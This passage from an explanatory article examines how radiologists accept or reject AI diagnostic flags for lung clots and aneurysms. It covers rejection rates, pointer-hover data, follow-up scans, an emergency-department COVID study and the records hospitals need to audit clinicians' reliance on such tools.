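One department improves greatly and the other gets much worse, yet their rejection rates are identical. Even an expert who reviewed every flag rejected in the second year would find no difference between them, because both rejected 115 false flags and five true ones. They differ in the flags they accepted, as the first department accepted 15 false flags that year and the second accepted 185.

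Death rates don't settle the question either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the tool to 5.1% after it, more than chance would explain. The AI may not have caused the increase, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Only about 12% of the patients had a clot diagnosis, so a change in how well radiologists judged flags might hardly affect the overall death rate. The researchers plan to estimate the tool's effect on patients by using its staggered introduction and the nearly random way hospitals assign patients to radiologists.

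If tiredness leads to automation bias, radiologists should reject fewer flags at night. They rejected 15.4% on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, but this difference could be due to chance.

#### Radiologists who reject half the flags

The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% at the start to zero by the fifth year, but the most sceptical 5% still rejected about half or more of their flags. Women rejected 11.6% of flags on average and men 18.0%. Experience made no clear difference, unlike in the mammography experiments, where experienced readers were better at resisting wrong advice.

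Some of the variation is probably due to chance. Of the 169 radiologists with AI results, the 85 who read the fewest scans read only 1,920 between them, an average of two or three flags each. A radiologist who normally rejects 16% of flags and sees four has about a one in eight chance of rejecting at least two, and would then appear in the data as someone who rejects half or more.

The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the pointer over an alert's preview, which shows the key slice with its heat map. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this hover rate.

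| Average hover rate | Flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 26% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 19.2% |

Radiologists who hovered least and those who hovered most rejected about twice as many flags as those in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered least bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it.

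Other explanations are possible. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so some had probably already found the clot and didn't need the preview. The log records every hover as lasting one minute, so it can't distinguish a glance from a careful look. The hover rates are also averages for each radiologist, so they don't show whether radiologists rejected the particular flags they had hovered over. The log does show that even the last group skipped the preview on more than half of their alerts.

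#### What follow-up scans can reveal

A second scan might show who was right when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The reported percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected an AI flag on the first scan in only about 26 of these 1,375 patients, and that only the radiologist had reported a clot in about 48.

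| First scan | Patients | Both found a clot on the second scan | Neither did | Only the radiologist did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI reported a clot | 26 | 8 (31%) | 17 (65%) | 1 (4%) |
| Only the radiologist reported a clot | 48 | 7 (15%) | 26 (54%) | 15 (31%) |

The radiologist may have wrongly dismissed clots in the eight patients in the first row, but those patients may also have developed new clots between the scans. Among patients whose first scan looked clear to both the radiologist and the AI, no more than 13% had a different result on the second. The rate was 31% among the 26 patients whose AI flags the radiologist rejected, which suggests that some of those flags were correct, but the group is too small to estimate how many.

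The second row is even harder to interpret. Doctors normally prescribe blood thinners after a radiologist reports a clot, so if the next scan is clear, the treatment may have worked or there may never have been a clot. Patients who return within a month are also unlikely to be typical, since doctors usually have a reason to order another scan.

### An emergency department where diagnoses didn't change

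In a review, Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Carlile and colleagues in which 45 doctors in an emergency department received results from an AI tool, with Grad-CAM heat maps, while assessing real patients. The tool looked for COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. According to the review, it was highly accurate, but the doctors didn't change their diagnoses.

The result could mean that the doctors ignored good advice or that they already agreed with most of it. If a doctor and the AI agree on 90 of 100 patients, at most 10 diagnoses could change, and the doctor may have good reasons to keep some of those, such as a patient's symptoms or a swab test. The AI could also have affected other decisions, such as whether to isolate a patient, without changing the diagnosis.

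Ud Din and colleagues call this the only real-time prospective deployment in their review, but elsewhere they count four studies with real or nearly real patient encounters. One of the others covered three centres and used AI to help grade narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. It reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the emergency department's experience isn't universal.

### What a hospital has to record

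Hospitals can collect better evidence than any of these studies had. *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, a news report by Russo, describes a useful example from Northwell Health, a US hospital network. An Aidoc tool searched 3,856 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in weakened artery walls. The tool ran in "shadow mode", so radiologists read the scans as usual without seeing its results. Independent specialists then settled disagreements between the tool and the radiologists.

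The AI reported 101 findings that weren't in the radiologists' reports. Of these, 55 were real aneurysms and 46 were false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI had missed. If they had seen the 101 findings and rejected them all because they hadn't noticed anything there, they would have been wrong 55 times. They might well have accepted many of them after a second look, but the study can't show that because it ran in shadow mode, where radiologists didn't see the AI's findings. The specialists reviewed only disagreements, so the study couldn't count aneurysms that both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

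A hospital could estimate how many of the AI's flags its radiologists should reject by running it in shadow mode for a few months. At Northwell, 22% of the AI's findings were false. If radiologists there rejected only 5% of findings, they would almost certainly be accepting false ones, and if they rejected 50%, they would be discarding real aneurysms. Even a rejection rate near 22% wouldn't prove that they were rejecting the false ones.

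Once clinicians can see the outputs, a hospital needs several records for each scan.

| Record | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| The output, score, threshold and software version | To distinguish a change in the tool from a change in the clinicians |
| When the clinician saw the output | To distinguish a rejection from an output nobody looked at |
| The clinician's answer before seeing the output | To count the answers that changed afterwards |
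| The final answer, with a reason for any rejection | To distinguish a wrong output from a right one that didn't matter |
| An independent diagnosis for a sample of scans | To find out who was right |

Without a reason on file, an auditor might count the Singapore doctor's decision about her recovering patient as underreliance.

Any expert who provides the independent diagnosis should see neither the AI's output nor the original report. Reviewing every disagreement is feasible. The lung-clot study had about 1,780 disagreements in five years, roughly one a day across eight sites. At 10 minutes each, an expert could review them in about 60 hours a year.

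The expert also has to review a random sample of the flags that radiologists accepted, because radiologists who rely too much on the AI accept false ones. In the second year, a sample of 100 would contain about two false flags in the department that learned and 21 in the one that stopped checking. The expert could detect a difference that large in a day or two.

Random samples work less well for scans that both the radiologist and the AI read as negative. If one in 200 of these scans contained a missed clot, an expert would have to read an average of 200 to find one. It would take less work to search patients' records for clots that doctors diagnosed in the following month and then re-examine the earlier scans. This method misses patients who went to another hospital or never received a diagnosis.

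A hospital can judge a whole department with these records much sooner than it can judge one person. If an expert reviews 200 rejected flags and finds that 30% were correct, the department's true rate probably lies between 24% and 36%. A radiologist who sees 20 flags a year and rejects three would need more than 60 years to produce 200 rejections.
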